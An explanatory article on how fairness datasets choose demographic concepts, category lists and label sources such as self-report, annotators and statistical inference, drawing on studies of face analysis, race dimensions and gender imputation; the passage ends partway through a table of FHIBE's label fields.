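# Choosing demographic categories and labels for fairness datasets: self-report, annotators and inference

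## Protected attributes, categories and sources of labels

A fairness dataset is a collection of photographs, records or texts that researchers use to test whether an AI system treats groups of people differently. Each person in it has labels such as "woman", "Black" or "aged 20 to 29". Choosing different groups, or assigning people to them differently, can change the test result for the same system.

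Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 Instagram portraits that posters had tagged with a gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags, and ran them through commercial face analysis services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. If #woman and #transwoman are both counted as women, and #man and #transman as men, Amazon's service classified 665 of 700 women (95.0%) and 550 of 700 men (78.6%) correctly. On these labels it does far worse for men, almost entirely because it classified 134 trans men as female.

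If human annotators had labelled the same photographs, seen the trans men exactly as Amazon's classifier did, and agreed with every other hashtag, the 134 photographs would move into the women's group, where Amazon's answers would count as correct. The scores would become 95.8% for women (799 of 834) and 97.2% for men (550 of 566), so the 16-point gap would shrink to about one point, in men's favour. Nobody collected such labels, but the classifier's output is the same in both calculations.

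"Woman" could also mean anyone whom software predicts to be a woman. If the tester takes those predictions from the service under test, the service scores 100% for both groups because its output is being compared with itself. If the predictions come from another classifier, the results depend heavily on which one. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that, on one set of computer-generated faces of Black women, the classifier InsightFace recognised 39.5% as female, while FairFace's classifier recognised at least 95.5%.

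### Why a fairness test needs group labels

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or policy restricts discrimination. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) lists other names for it, including "sensitive features" and "demographic attributes", and notes that writers mostly use all of these terms to mean a column in a dataset, with little thought about what the column captures.

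A fairness test looks for a disparity: a difference between groups in an outcome or in a system's error rate. For error rates and two groups A and B,

disparity = (errors on people labelled A ÷ people labelled A) − (errors on people labelled B ÷ people labelled B).

The labels determine all four numbers, so moving one person from A to B changes both rates. Without labels, neither rate can be calculated. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) gives the example of software that detects skin cancer as accurately as experts do. Nobody can measure how accurate it is on different skin colours unless the test images are labelled for skin colour. Andrus and Villeneuve recount that many US states and localities left race out of their records during the COVID-19 pandemic, which largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were to the virus.

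The test is still necessary when the attribute is removed from a system's inputs, because the system can still use variables that correlate with race or sex. The results have often been just as discriminatory as those of the process the system replaced.

### Concept, categories and source

CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs, has a label called "Male" that combines three separate decisions. As *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out, the label sorts people by appearance, has no category for non-binary people and does not record how anyone identifies.

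The designer has to choose a concept, a taxonomy and a source for each label. The concept is what the label describes. For gender, that might be a person's own identity or a perceived attribute, the category in which others place the person, which can differ from that identity. The taxonomy is the list of categories, with their definitions, their nesting and the rules for choosing more than one. The source is the person or program that assigns the label. Together these choices make up an operationalisation, the procedure that turns a concept such as race into a recorded label.

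In FairFace, a set of face photographs built for fairness testing, the race labels record how strangers see a face. The taxonomy has seven groups, and each face gets only one. The label comes from a majority vote among three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) therefore uses the clumsy but accurate term "black-annotated" instead of "Black" for this dataset. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) finds that detectors did worse on masculine-presenting people in 19 of 24 pairings of dataset and model. It limits the finding to how people present because an annotator cannot infer gender identity from a picture.

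Sometimes the categories in a benchmark have to match those of the system under test. Buolamwini and Gebru used two gender categories in their benchmark of 1,270 parliamentarians from six countries because every company they evaluated offered only "female" and "male", according to the project's page at the MIT Media Lab. The page also describes this view of gender as reductionist. In the Instagram test, 1,050 photographs had the hashtags #agender, #genderqueer or #nonbinary. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker set accuracy for these at 0% because no service could return a correct answer. Annotating the same pictures with two categories would have hidden this failure by labeling everyone in them "man" or "woman".

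### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable to the degree that repeated labelling gives the same answer, and valid to the degree that they measure the intended concept. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, explains that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

A label can be valid only as a measure of a stated concept. One man in the Instagram study had tagged his picture #transman and written of severe dysphoria, distress over the mismatch between his gender and his body or how other people see him. Every service classified him as female. That label is reliable, because independent classifiers agree on it, but it is wrong as a measure of his gender. It may still be valid as a measure of how face-analysis software classifies him.

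This is also why adding annotators helps less than one might hope. If three annotators each err independently on 10% of faces, their majority vote errs on only 2.8%. If they all misread the same photographs in the same way, the vote still errs on 10%, and their perfect agreement looks like a sign of quality.

### Five ways to obtain a label

The US federal standard for race and ethnicity data, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15), lists four ways to collect the data. The current text is in the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024).

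In self-report, people state their own race or ethnicity. The directive prefers this method wherever possible. In proxy reporting, someone who knows the person answers for them, as a parent might for a child. (Fairness researchers also use "proxy" to mean a variable that stands in for another, such as a postcode for race.) In record matching, the collector copies the answer from an existing record. In observer identification, an observer picks the category that seems to fit best.

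Labels from matched records can be no more accurate than the original entries. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition benchmark, takes its race and colour labels from politicians' self-declarations in official records. This avoids annotator noise, but electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare, so the labels are best read as administrative declarations.

Much AI research relies on a fifth method, statistical inference. An inferred label is a category or probability that a statistical or AI model produces from data such as a name, an address or a photograph. The best-known example for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race probabilities from surname and address. SPD 15 mentions imputation, the filling of gaps by estimate, but treats it as data editing rather than data collection. An annotator label is one that a human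 observer assigns from an image, recording, name or text. Inferred and annotator labels are both third-party labels, meaning that the person they describe did not provide them.

Some material can only have third-party labels. A generated face, for example, has no identity to report, so an audit of generated faces can only concern their appearance. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audits eight image generators and labels the faces with FairFace's classifier. It first checked the classifier on photographs of real people, where accuracy was 97% for gender and about 90% for race in four categories.

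Andrus and Villeneuve compare the drawbacks and advantages of self-report, annotators and inference. Self-report probably gives the most accurate labels but leaves the most missing, because many people decline to answer. Annotators can fill the gaps, but their labels are less accurate and paying them becomes prohibitively expensive for large datasets. Inference has the greatest risk of error when used alone, but it is common largely because it is cheap and works at any scale. This ranking by accuracy assumes that the concept being measured is identity. Where discrimination probably follows from how people look, Andrus and Villeneuve accept that annotators can produce a small, high-quality dataset.

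Dataset designers could also copy SPD 15's documentation rule unchanged. For statistical surveys, agencies must record the collection method and how they filled in missing answers, and make both available to data users.

### Where well-known datasets got their labels

AI researchers have mostly not kept such records. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 face image databases. Of these, 25 contained only summary figures for race or gender, and just one of the 25 cited any source for its categories. Another 33 had labels for individual images, but across all 92, the creators rarely described how they had assigned the labels.

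Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) conducted a broader survey in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, covering 226 datasets from 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. They sorted well-known examples by the source of the demographic labels. The table gives a selection and reflects the field as of 2022.

| Source of the label | Examples |
|---|---|
| The person | Adult (a US census survey), HMDA (US mortgage applications), Law School, MovieLens, Bing US Queries |
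| An expert | Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset) |
| Non-expert annotators | CelebA, Diversity in Faces, FairFace, Occupations in Google Images |
| A machine-learning model | Racial Faces in the Wild, BUPT Faces, UTK Face, Instagram Photos |
| A model together with annotators | FairFace, Open Images |
| Rules or reference works | Bias in Bios (pronouns and gendered nouns), RtGender (Wikipedia), TwitterAAE |

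The source of the labels depends on the type of data. Surveys and sign-up forms yield self-reports because someone planned the question in advance. Most face datasets start from pictures gathered from the web, so their creators cannot ask the people shown. The expert in the second row was a dermatologist, who graded skin type on a six-point clinical scale. Appearance is a much better basis for judging skin type than for judging race.

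Self-reported labels are still limited by the categories people can choose from. Bing US Queries took gender from users' registrations, but the form offered only two options, so the dataset misrepresents non-binary users or leaves them out. Fabris and colleagues found no dataset in which people had described themselves in their own words. They also found that creators who used models or annotators rarely reported how accurate the labels were, and very rarely reported how much annotators agreed.

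German Credit, a file of loan applicants from the 1970s, is the third most used dataset in the survey's collection. Dozens of studies have used it, many with sex as the protected attribute, but the file has no separate variable for sex. It has a code that combines sex with marital status, and a correction published in 2019 showed that nobody can reliably recover sex from it. Articles that treated the code as sex kept appearing afterwards. The code is consistent, since everyone who downloads the file gets the same values, but that does not make it a valid measure of sex.

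Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, asked the people in their photographs to report their own ancestry by world region and allowed more than one answer. According to Nature Asia, their dataset, FHIBE, has more self-reported annotations than the 27 earlier datasets they compared it with, and they acknowledge that it was difficult and expensive to make. But researchers in 2026 still use CelebA's "Male" label and FairFace's predictions.

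### Measurement modelling

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, gave fairness researchers a way to describe what goes wrong in a case like German Credit. They borrowed it from psychology, education and political science, where researchers routinely study constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. A measurement model links a construct to something observable through a set of assumptions.

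Their simplest example is height. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th measurement is *ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*, where *εₙ* is the error. If the errors average to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches *h*. On dating profiles, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The error depends on gender, so adding more profiles will not correct a comparison between men and women.

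Measuring a true construct, such as socioeconomic status, requires two assumptions. Someone who uses income as the measure assumes that income reflects status and that the recorded income is correct. The first assumption fails for a rich artist with low earnings. The second failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up wages over a rolling month and so counted two monthly payments of £1,000 as £2,000 a month when both fell in the same window.

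Anyone who uses FairFace's race labels as a measure of race assumes that race can be judged from appearance and that each person belongs in exactly one of seven groups. Anyone who uses the labels to compare error rates between groups usually also assumes that annotators mislabel members of every group equally often. Any one of these three assumptions could be false even if the other two are true.

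Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, which work best as questions about a label. One is whether the label agrees with an established measure of the same construct. Agreement with a poor measure proves little, since two face classifiers that learned from similar annotations may share the same mistakes. Another is whether the label accidentally captures something else. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) contains a likely example. It scored face detectors on corrupted photographs, with lower scores better. In one dataset, where people stated their own gender, the two people who chose an answer other than "man" or "woman" had an error score of 4.9%. In another, where crowdworkers judged gender presentation, people marked "Unknown" (excluding those marked as young) scored 19.9%. Reading both figures as results for non-binary people would be a mistake,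 because workers may have chosen "Unknown" when the face was small or partly hidden, which also makes it harder to detect.

Jacobs and Wallach call race and gender essentially contested constructs because people understand them in several, sometimes conflicting, ways that vary between cultures and over time. No single operationalisation is likely to capture such a construct fully. Some research traditions insist on one agreed understanding before measurement, but Jacobs and Wallach ask only that designers state which understanding they have used. This is more workable because dataset designers cannot wait for agreement on what race is. Jacobs and Wallach would ideally have people report these attributes themselves, and they regard inference as "fraught" even when done carefully. Self-report suits identity well, but it is less suitable where the harm depends on how a person appears to a landlord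 or a camera, which is one reason to keep more than one label for the same attribute.

A designer first chooses the concept to measure, because it determines which sources can work. An annotator with a photograph can record how someone looks but not their sexuality. The designer then lists the categories and checks what the law allows them to ask and store before picking a source. The choice of source may mean revising the list. For example, SPD 15 encourages agencies to use its seven broad categories, rather than more detailed ones, when they rely on visual observation. An observer would have little chance of telling a Jamaican from a Haitian by sight. Once the labels exist, the designer has to estimate how many are wrong and how far those errors shift the measured disparity, decide which label each published figure will use, and settle how the categories can change later while keeping new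 results comparable with old ones.

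## Deciding what the label should measure

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, gave high risk scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones. The company that developed COMPAS disputed the analysis, but both sides used race labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that one of the ProPublica journalists did not know how the county had classified people. Police records of race can come from the person's own answer, another official record or an officer's impression, and the same person's race can differ between records in one jurisdiction. ProPublica's finding might therefore apply to people who identify as Black, people whom officers saw as Black, or a mixture.

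### The dimensions of race

*The multiple dimensions of race* (Roth, 2016) separates six things that people call "race": racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype (physical features) and racial ancestry. They are correlated but distinct, and the choice among them can significantly change how much inequality a study finds. Hanna and colleagues adapted Roth's list into a table, shortened below, that pairs each dimension with outcomes it may suit.

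| Dimension | What it is | Usual way to record it | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person sees themselves, with no set options | Open-ended question | Voting, political mobilisation, social networks |
| Self-classification | The box a person ticks on a form | Closed question | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | The race others assign at first sight | Observer classifies immediately | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
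| Observed race, from interaction | The race others assign after noticing an accent or surname | Observer classifies after talking to the person | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | The race a person thinks others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Features such as skin colour and hair texture | Observer's rating or a measurement | Discrimination, health care, segregation |

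People can supply three of these labels themselves: their identity, the box they tick on a form, and the race they think others see them as. If a dataset's documentation describes a label only as "self-reported", readers can't tell which of the three it records.

Hanna and colleagues left ancestry out of their table, noting that geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" to describe genetic ancestry. The US National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) treats ancestry and geography as building blocks of ethnicity, indigeneity and race. It also notes that geography can mean where someone was born, where they live or where their ancestors came from. A white South African might reasonably answer "Africa" or "Europe" to a question about ancestral region, so a designer who asks about ancestry has to say how far back to go.

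Legal classification is missing from Roth's six, but it has had large consequences. A US law of 1790 limited naturalisation to "free white" people, and racial limits lasted until 1952. During that period, lawyers cited Iranians both for and against other groups' claims to be white. Some Native American tribes still require members to have a minimum "blood quantum", a recorded fraction of Native ancestry. A designer needs a legal label when an outcome depends on official status, as eligibility for tribal membership does.

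Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race up differently because they start from a problem in causal research. Experimenters cannot randomly assign race the way they can assign a drug. Sen and Wasow therefore treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which can change. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Researchers can then expose people to a racial cue and measure the reaction, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element.

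Experimenters can signal race by swapping the surnames on otherwise identical job applications. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), shows that about 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black and 98% of those with the surname Yoder are white. The slides also quote research on how the importance of each element of race varies by country. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category does. In Guatemala, racial and ethnic categories play a larger role. A Haitian dataset with only racial categories would put most people in one group and miss much of the inequality.

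### The dimensions of gender

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) contains a similar table for gender, based largely on the one for race. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or some other gender. Gender expression covers the observable characteristics they exhibit. Gender presentation is narrower, covering the clothing, cosmetics or tone of voice they use to be perceived as a particular gender. Perceived gender is what others observe. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as hormones and genetics, and matters most for health care and reproductive justice. Gender as a social position, an idea from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, concerns how others view and treat someone and how law and the economy structure that person's life.

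A person's perceived gender depends on the information the observer has. Dong and Wang give the example of a woman called Alex, whom a recruiter might take for a man from her name and a woman from her appearance. A useful label would include the basis for the perception, as in "perceived gender from a written name" or "perceived gender from a photograph".

Their table omits legal gender, the marker on a passport or birth certificate, just as Roth's list omits legal classification. Legal gender may differ from both identity and appearance, and it is usually what a designer gets by copying labels from official records.

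### Matching the dimension to the use

Hanna and colleagues argue that the use of a dataset should determine which dimension its labels record, because the same person can be classified differently on different dimensions. Studies in health care have found people whose own answer differs from their medical record, an interviewer's classification or their death certificate. Different dimensions are also associated with different outcomes, so a measure that does not reflect the social process behind an outcome can misrepresent or understate a disparity.

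A fairness test may not need racial labels at all. A survey of predictive policing in 13 US jurisdictions found that in nine of them, the systems took in data generated while the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Researchers can identify this serious fairness problem without labeling anyone by race.

The pairings in the table are best treated as starting guesses. For example, the table lists socioeconomic disparities under observed race and phenotype. But Hanna and colleagues also cite Howell and Emerson's comparison of five ways of measuring race, in which a five-category measure of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health. A label can predict an outcome well without describing how the outcome came about, but the result is a good reason to check a pairing before relying on it.

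#### A recruiter or host who sees a name or photograph

A recruiter who discriminates by race responds to the race they perceive, since they never see the applicant's answer on a diversity form. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend focusing on perceived traits rather than actual ones. Researchers can then also identify when the "treatment" happens, which is when the decision-maker forms the perception. Rose (2022) likewise argues that researchers should measure how differently decision-makers perceive people, rather than rely on race as coded in the data.

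Labelling applicants by how they identify can hide part of the discrimination that depends on how recruiters perceive them. Suppose recruiters interview 20% of the applicants they take to be white and 10% of those they take to be Black. If they mistake one in five applicants who identify as Black for white, and make no other mistakes, the interview rate for applicants who identify as Black is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. The measured gap is then 8 percentage points, although the gap between applicants perceived as white and those perceived as Black is 10.

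Airbnb measures perceived race in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020 with the civil rights group Color Of Change. An outside partner records the race it perceives from guests' first names and profile photographs, and Airbnb compares how often guests in each group succeed in booking. The labels are suitable only if the people assigning them perceive race roughly as hosts do. For recruitment, Dong and Wang suggest surveying recruiters themselves.

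#### An optical sensor

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light and can distort the reading, so the label should record skin colour where the sensor sits. How the patient identifies and what a nurse assumes don't affect the reading. Race is a poor substitute for skin colour because every racial group includes a wide range of skin tones.

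"Skin colour" still needs a definition. The Fitzpatrick scale, used by dermatologists, was designed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and takes account of hair, eyes and history of sunburn. The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten shades and covers a broader range of skin tones. A pilot study in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) found that experts understood the task differently. Photographers judged the skin visible in the picture and corrected for the lighting, while dermatologists were more likely to try to judge the skin under the clothes. Schumann and colleagues chose photographers because they wanted to know how people perceive skin tone socially.

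When someone judges skin tone by eye for an oximeter test, their guess about the person's race can affect the tone they see. An instrument reading avoids this. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers test oximeters on people across the Monk skin tone scale and also measure each person's pigmentation with an instrument.

A hospital that wants to know whether Black patients receive oxygen later than white patients also needs race labels, because staff decisions can add to the sensor's error or offset it.

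#### Access to services and representation

If a public agency wants to know whether non-binary people can complete its online form, it can identify them only by their own answers. The same applies to a company asking whether its staff include people of every background. Schumann and colleagues make a similar distinction for computer vision. They consider self-report suited to questions about how a model treats users' identities, and third-party labels suited to questions about how it performs across perceived attributes.

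The format of a self-report question should depend on how the answers will be used. An employer comparing its workforce with the census needs employees to classify themselves in the census categories, because the census figures come from closed questions. An open-ended question about identity would be better for learning which groups the form leaves out.

Some harms involve two dimensions. For example, a chatbot misgenders a user when it assigns a gender that contradicts the user's identity, so a tester needs both the chatbot's output and the user's self-reported gender.

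### Keeping several labels for one attribute

A dataset built for one narrow test may need only one label, but a public benchmark may need several because its creators cannot know every use in advance. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting multiple measures of race where possible.

Using several labels can also help locate a problem. If a hiring gap is large by perceived race but small by self-identified race, the recruiters' perceptions are a likely place to look. If the gap is just as large among people whose race recruiters misperceive, something else may be responsible, such as the schools people attended. *Making the Most of Multiple Measures*, by Saperstein, Kizer and Penner (2016), notes that most social science research on racial inequality uses a single measure of race, although race affects people's lives through both identity and perception. *Capturing Complexity in the United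 States* (2012) reports that analyses using both dimensions reveal more complex patterns of advantage and disadvantage than standard methods.

Results stop being comparable if each team chooses a different label, but using a single column called "race" does not prevent this. The US census relied on interviewers' judgement until 1960, when it began asking people to state their own race. The race variable in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, made the same change. Anyone who compares earlier and later figures from either source is comparing interviewers' judgements with self-reports, though both are called "race". To stay comparable, a benchmark can keep one label that matches other datasets and add others beside it.

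Each extra label costs money to collect, and each sensitive one increases the damage if the data leak. Self-report is expensive, and Schumann and colleagues add that it tends to produce "clean" images, unlike the varied pictures a deployed system processes. A designer can reduce both the expense and the potential damage by collecting the second label for only a random subset. That subset is enough to show how often the labels disagree, but it may include too few people to measure the gap for a small group.

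A more serious worry is that using several labels gives a company more chances to find a flattering result. Suppose a biased system has a 20% chance of passing a fairness test under any one label. If the company tries three labels whose results are independent and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Labels for the same attribute overlap heavily, so the real increase would be smaller. The company should name its main label before seeing any results and publish the results for every label.

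A person's self-reported race can depend on the outcome being studied. Hanna and colleagues describe research by Saperstein and Penner suggesting that people whose income rises may be more likely to "lighten" themselves in later surveys, and that people who lose a job or go to prison may "darken" themselves. If a study records race after an arrest, the arrest may have influenced the label. This is a reason not to always rank self-report first among several labels, as some would, even though people have the best claim to say who they are and Howell and Emerson's comparison supports self-report for some outcomes.

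Self-report should take priority whenever a label claims to state someone's identity, but not for every use.

### An audit with a fixed ranking of labels

Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023), in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, ranked label sources without regard to use. They audited 60 datasets, 52 of faces and eight of chest X-rays. The fairness score for a face dataset is

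*F* = Σ(*rᵢ* × *vᵢ*) + *l*,

where the sum covers sex, skin tone, ethnicity and age. For each attribute, *r* is the share of a fixed list of subgroups that the dataset includes, and *v* measures how evenly it represents them. The label score *l* is 1 for self-reported labels, 0.67 for labels from a classifier and 0.33 for labels from human observers. The maximum for *F* is 5.

Mittal and colleagues rank classifiers above human annotators partly because a trained classifier gives consistent answers and annotators may not. They also cite research that found machine labels more reliable for deep learning, though they acknowledge that views of reliability may vary with the task. But consistent labels can be invalid. For a test of discrimination by recruiters, labels from people who resemble recruiters may be the best available, yet Mittal and colleagues would score them 0.33.

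The formula also discourages designers from keeping several labels, because a dataset with mixed sources gets the average of their scores. If its creators add observers' labels to self-reports, *l* falls from 1 to (1 + 0.33) ÷ 2 = 0.665, even though the dataset still contains every self-report and can be used to answer more questions. Casual Conversations, a video dataset from Meta, deliberately combines sources. Participants reported their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone.

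UTKFace, whose demographic labels come from a machine-learning model, received the highest fairness score in the audit, 2.71. Auditors could instead ask designers to state a use, then score how well each label fits it.

### Can anyone legitimately predict gender?

Matching the label to the use raises a moral problem for gender, because it can mean labelling people without asking them. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined how researchers use automatic gender recognition, software that identifies gender from photographs or video. Vice reports that Keyes studied 58 papers. Researchers treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time. In research specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physiological more than 80% of the time. Keyes argues that this model of gender erases transgender people, leaving their needs out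 of both research and design.

Keyes also rejects adding categories or including more trans people in the training data as a solution, calling a trans-inclusive system for defining someone's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". If people determine their own gender, a system that assigns it without their input takes that decision away from them, even when the label is correct. Keyes also warns that gender recognition could be used to control access to toilets, with potentially violent enforcement.

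Dong and Wang accept that gender prediction is wrong in this sense, but argue that its results can still be useful. They define prediction as any inference of gender, and imputation as prediction used only to audit or describe an existing process, with conclusions only about groups or structures. Every moral objection to prediction also applies to imputation.

They then distinguish legitimacy from validity. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By this definition, all gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree, for three kinds of reasons. The act of prediction can misgender people and takes away their authority over their own gender. The method reinforces norms about how men and women look or what they are called. The labels usually leave out or merge other genders. An illegitimate prediction should not override what a person says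 about their gender, but using it may still be permissible if a specific purpose justifies it, and only as far as that purpose requires.

A prediction can be valid without being legitimate. An oppressive state, for example, might accurately identify the people it wants to mistreat.

The writer Julia Serano distinguishes traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, from oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms and includes transphobia and homophobia. Traditional sexism often depends on perceived gender. For example, a man who harasses women in the street may also harass a non-binary person he takes for a woman. Imputed perceived gender can therefore be a valid measure of some traditional sexism. However, it will probably miss discrimination against non-binary people, and assigning genders without consent adds to oppositional sexism.

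Dong and Wang illustrate how legitimacy and validity combine with four ways of measuring gender disparities in employment.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Self-reported identity, to measure wage differences | Self-reported identity, to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| Illegitimate | Perceived gender imputed from online photographs, to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Perceived gender imputed from online photographs, to measure wage differences |

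"Invalid" is too strong for the top-right cell. In the recruiter example above, self-reported race still revealed 8 points of a 10-point gap. In a note, Dong and Wang say more cautiously that self-reported identity "may lead to less valid measurements".

#### Conditions for imputing gender

Dong and Wang would allow imputation only if it brings a benefit that nobody could otherwise achieve. Discovering a disparity is not enough if nothing changes as a result. There must also be no reasonable alternative, such as linking the data to records in which people stated their own gender. The imputed concept should be as narrow as the task allows, and the inputs should fit it. Clothing and hairstyle, which people can choose, are better evidence of perceived gender than facial measurements. The analyst should report only aggregate results, and calculate them from the model's continuous scores instead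 of assigning each person to a category.

Perceived gender is a suitable label for audits of image generators because generated people have no gender identity, so the software cannot misgender them. The labels can still reinforce stereotypes about what women and men look like. One team reduced this problem by assigning images to clusters of similar pictures instead of classifying each image directly.

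Software used to study screen time in films can misgender the actors, who are real people. Two such studies used mainly face-based models, although audiences also hear voices and notice how characters address each other. One used the label "androgynous" both when several genders were on screen and when the model was uncertain. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and consulting their biographies would probably give more valid results, despite the ethical problems of facial recognition. Their own conditions for imputation would rule it out wherever such an alternative is reasonable.

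They find nothing that makes it substantively less illegitimate to guess real people's gender from their names. The measurement could still be valid if it were presented only as the gender a reader perceives from a written name, and if suitable readers, such as recruiters, supplied the labels. Some researchers have merged a list of names linked to sex at birth with another linked to self-reported gender. This mixes two concepts and invalidates any disparity calculated from the merged list.

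Dong and Wang also worry about the consequences of calling all imputation invalid. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputed race to look for discrimination in car loans, companies and political opponents attacked its statistics to curtail its powers. This is a reason to judge each method carefully, though it doesn't show that any particular method works.

The remaining disagreement with Keyes is about whether the purpose can ever justify assigning someone a gender without consent. The conditions make no difference to someone who regards consent as an absolute requirement, but someone who also gives weight to undetected discrimination against women can accept the small number of audits that meet them and still reject most current practice. The same objection applies to annotators, since they can also assign a gender without consent. Recording "annotators perceived this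 person as a woman" makes a smaller claim than recording "woman", but Dong and Wang warn that even this can put strangers' perceptions above a person's identity.

### Tests that do not transfer between attributes

Fairness papers often introduce "a protected attribute *A* (e.g. race or gender)" and treat the choice of attribute as unimportant. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one attribute to another should explain why it still works. One benchmark applied stereotypes such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" to every group in its list. The resulting sentence about Asians is close to the opposite of the actual stereotype. Similarly, a model that assumes Asian people are good at maths repeats a harmful generalisation, but one that assumes women are good at maths does not.

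Demographic attributes also differ in how easily they can be inferred and how they change. Names and pronouns can reveal gender, and names can suggest race, but neither reveals disability. Reviewers still asked Wang to repeat a name-based analysis of race, this time for disability. Age changes predictably, so a date of birth is enough to update the label. Gender can change unpredictably, and a person's race can depend on the context, so a designer may have to ask people again.

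Two-category schemes also differ in how many people they leave out. Dividing Americans into Black and white omitted 11% of the population in 2023, while dividing them into men and women omits 1% to 2%. Dividing them into disabled and non-disabled omits nobody but groups together people with very different needs. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful, because "non-binary" means that they are not simply either.

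Wang accepts some reuse. For example, methods for measuring wage gaps between men and women can be extended to disabled people, whose disadvantage researchers have often overlooked.

Wang's main example is a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. A sensible test for gender changes the student's gender and checks that the teaching stays the same. Applying the same test to race could penalise a good tutor, because word problems that fit students' culture and language can help them learn. For age, the tutor has to keep its material suitable for adolescents without talking down to adults. Learning ability is probably the most relevant attribute, but a designer who starts from a standard list of protected attributes might not think to label it.

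## Drawing up the list of categories

A designer who decides to record self-classified race, for example, still has to choose the options on the form. For *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers that mentioned race, from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Twenty-four papers named specific racial categories, using 14 different schemes between them. Eleven used only Black and white, or close equivalents. Eight used more than two categories, with nine different lists among them. None used the exact list from the US census.

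Different questions can call for different lists, so the variety is less of a problem than the lack of explanation. Only nine of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories, although Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should spell out these decisions alongside their results. The reasons were often practical. One paper kept the categories of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office because its data already used them. Another reduced race to "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms it compared accept only two groups. A third had no sensitive attributes, so it used the first two-valued column in the file as a substitute.

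The review covers one conference in its early years, and one person did all the coding. But Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, also describes researchers paying little attention to justifying racial categories. A justification can be as short as "We merged these two groups because each had fewer than 40 people", which would be enough for a reader to judge the choice.

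### The lists in FHIBE

FHIBE, Sony's set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, is a useful example because its creators published every option they offered. The table reproduces some of the fields from the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*.

| Field | Options | Answers allowed | If no option fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | 5 world regions (required) and 22 sub-regions (optional) | Several | Nothing offered |
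| Pronouns | She/her/hers, he/him/his, they/them/theirs, ze/zir/zirs | Several | "None of the above" or "Prefer not to say" |
| Age | Age in years | One | Nothing offered |
| Natural skin tone | 6 colours | One | Nothing offered |
| Apparent skin tone | The same 6 colours, for each photograph | One | Nothing offered |
| Natural hair type | None, straight, wavy, curly, kinky-coily | One | "Not listed", with a write-in |
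| Disability (optional) | 6 kinds of difficulty | Several | "None of the above" or "Prefer not to say" |

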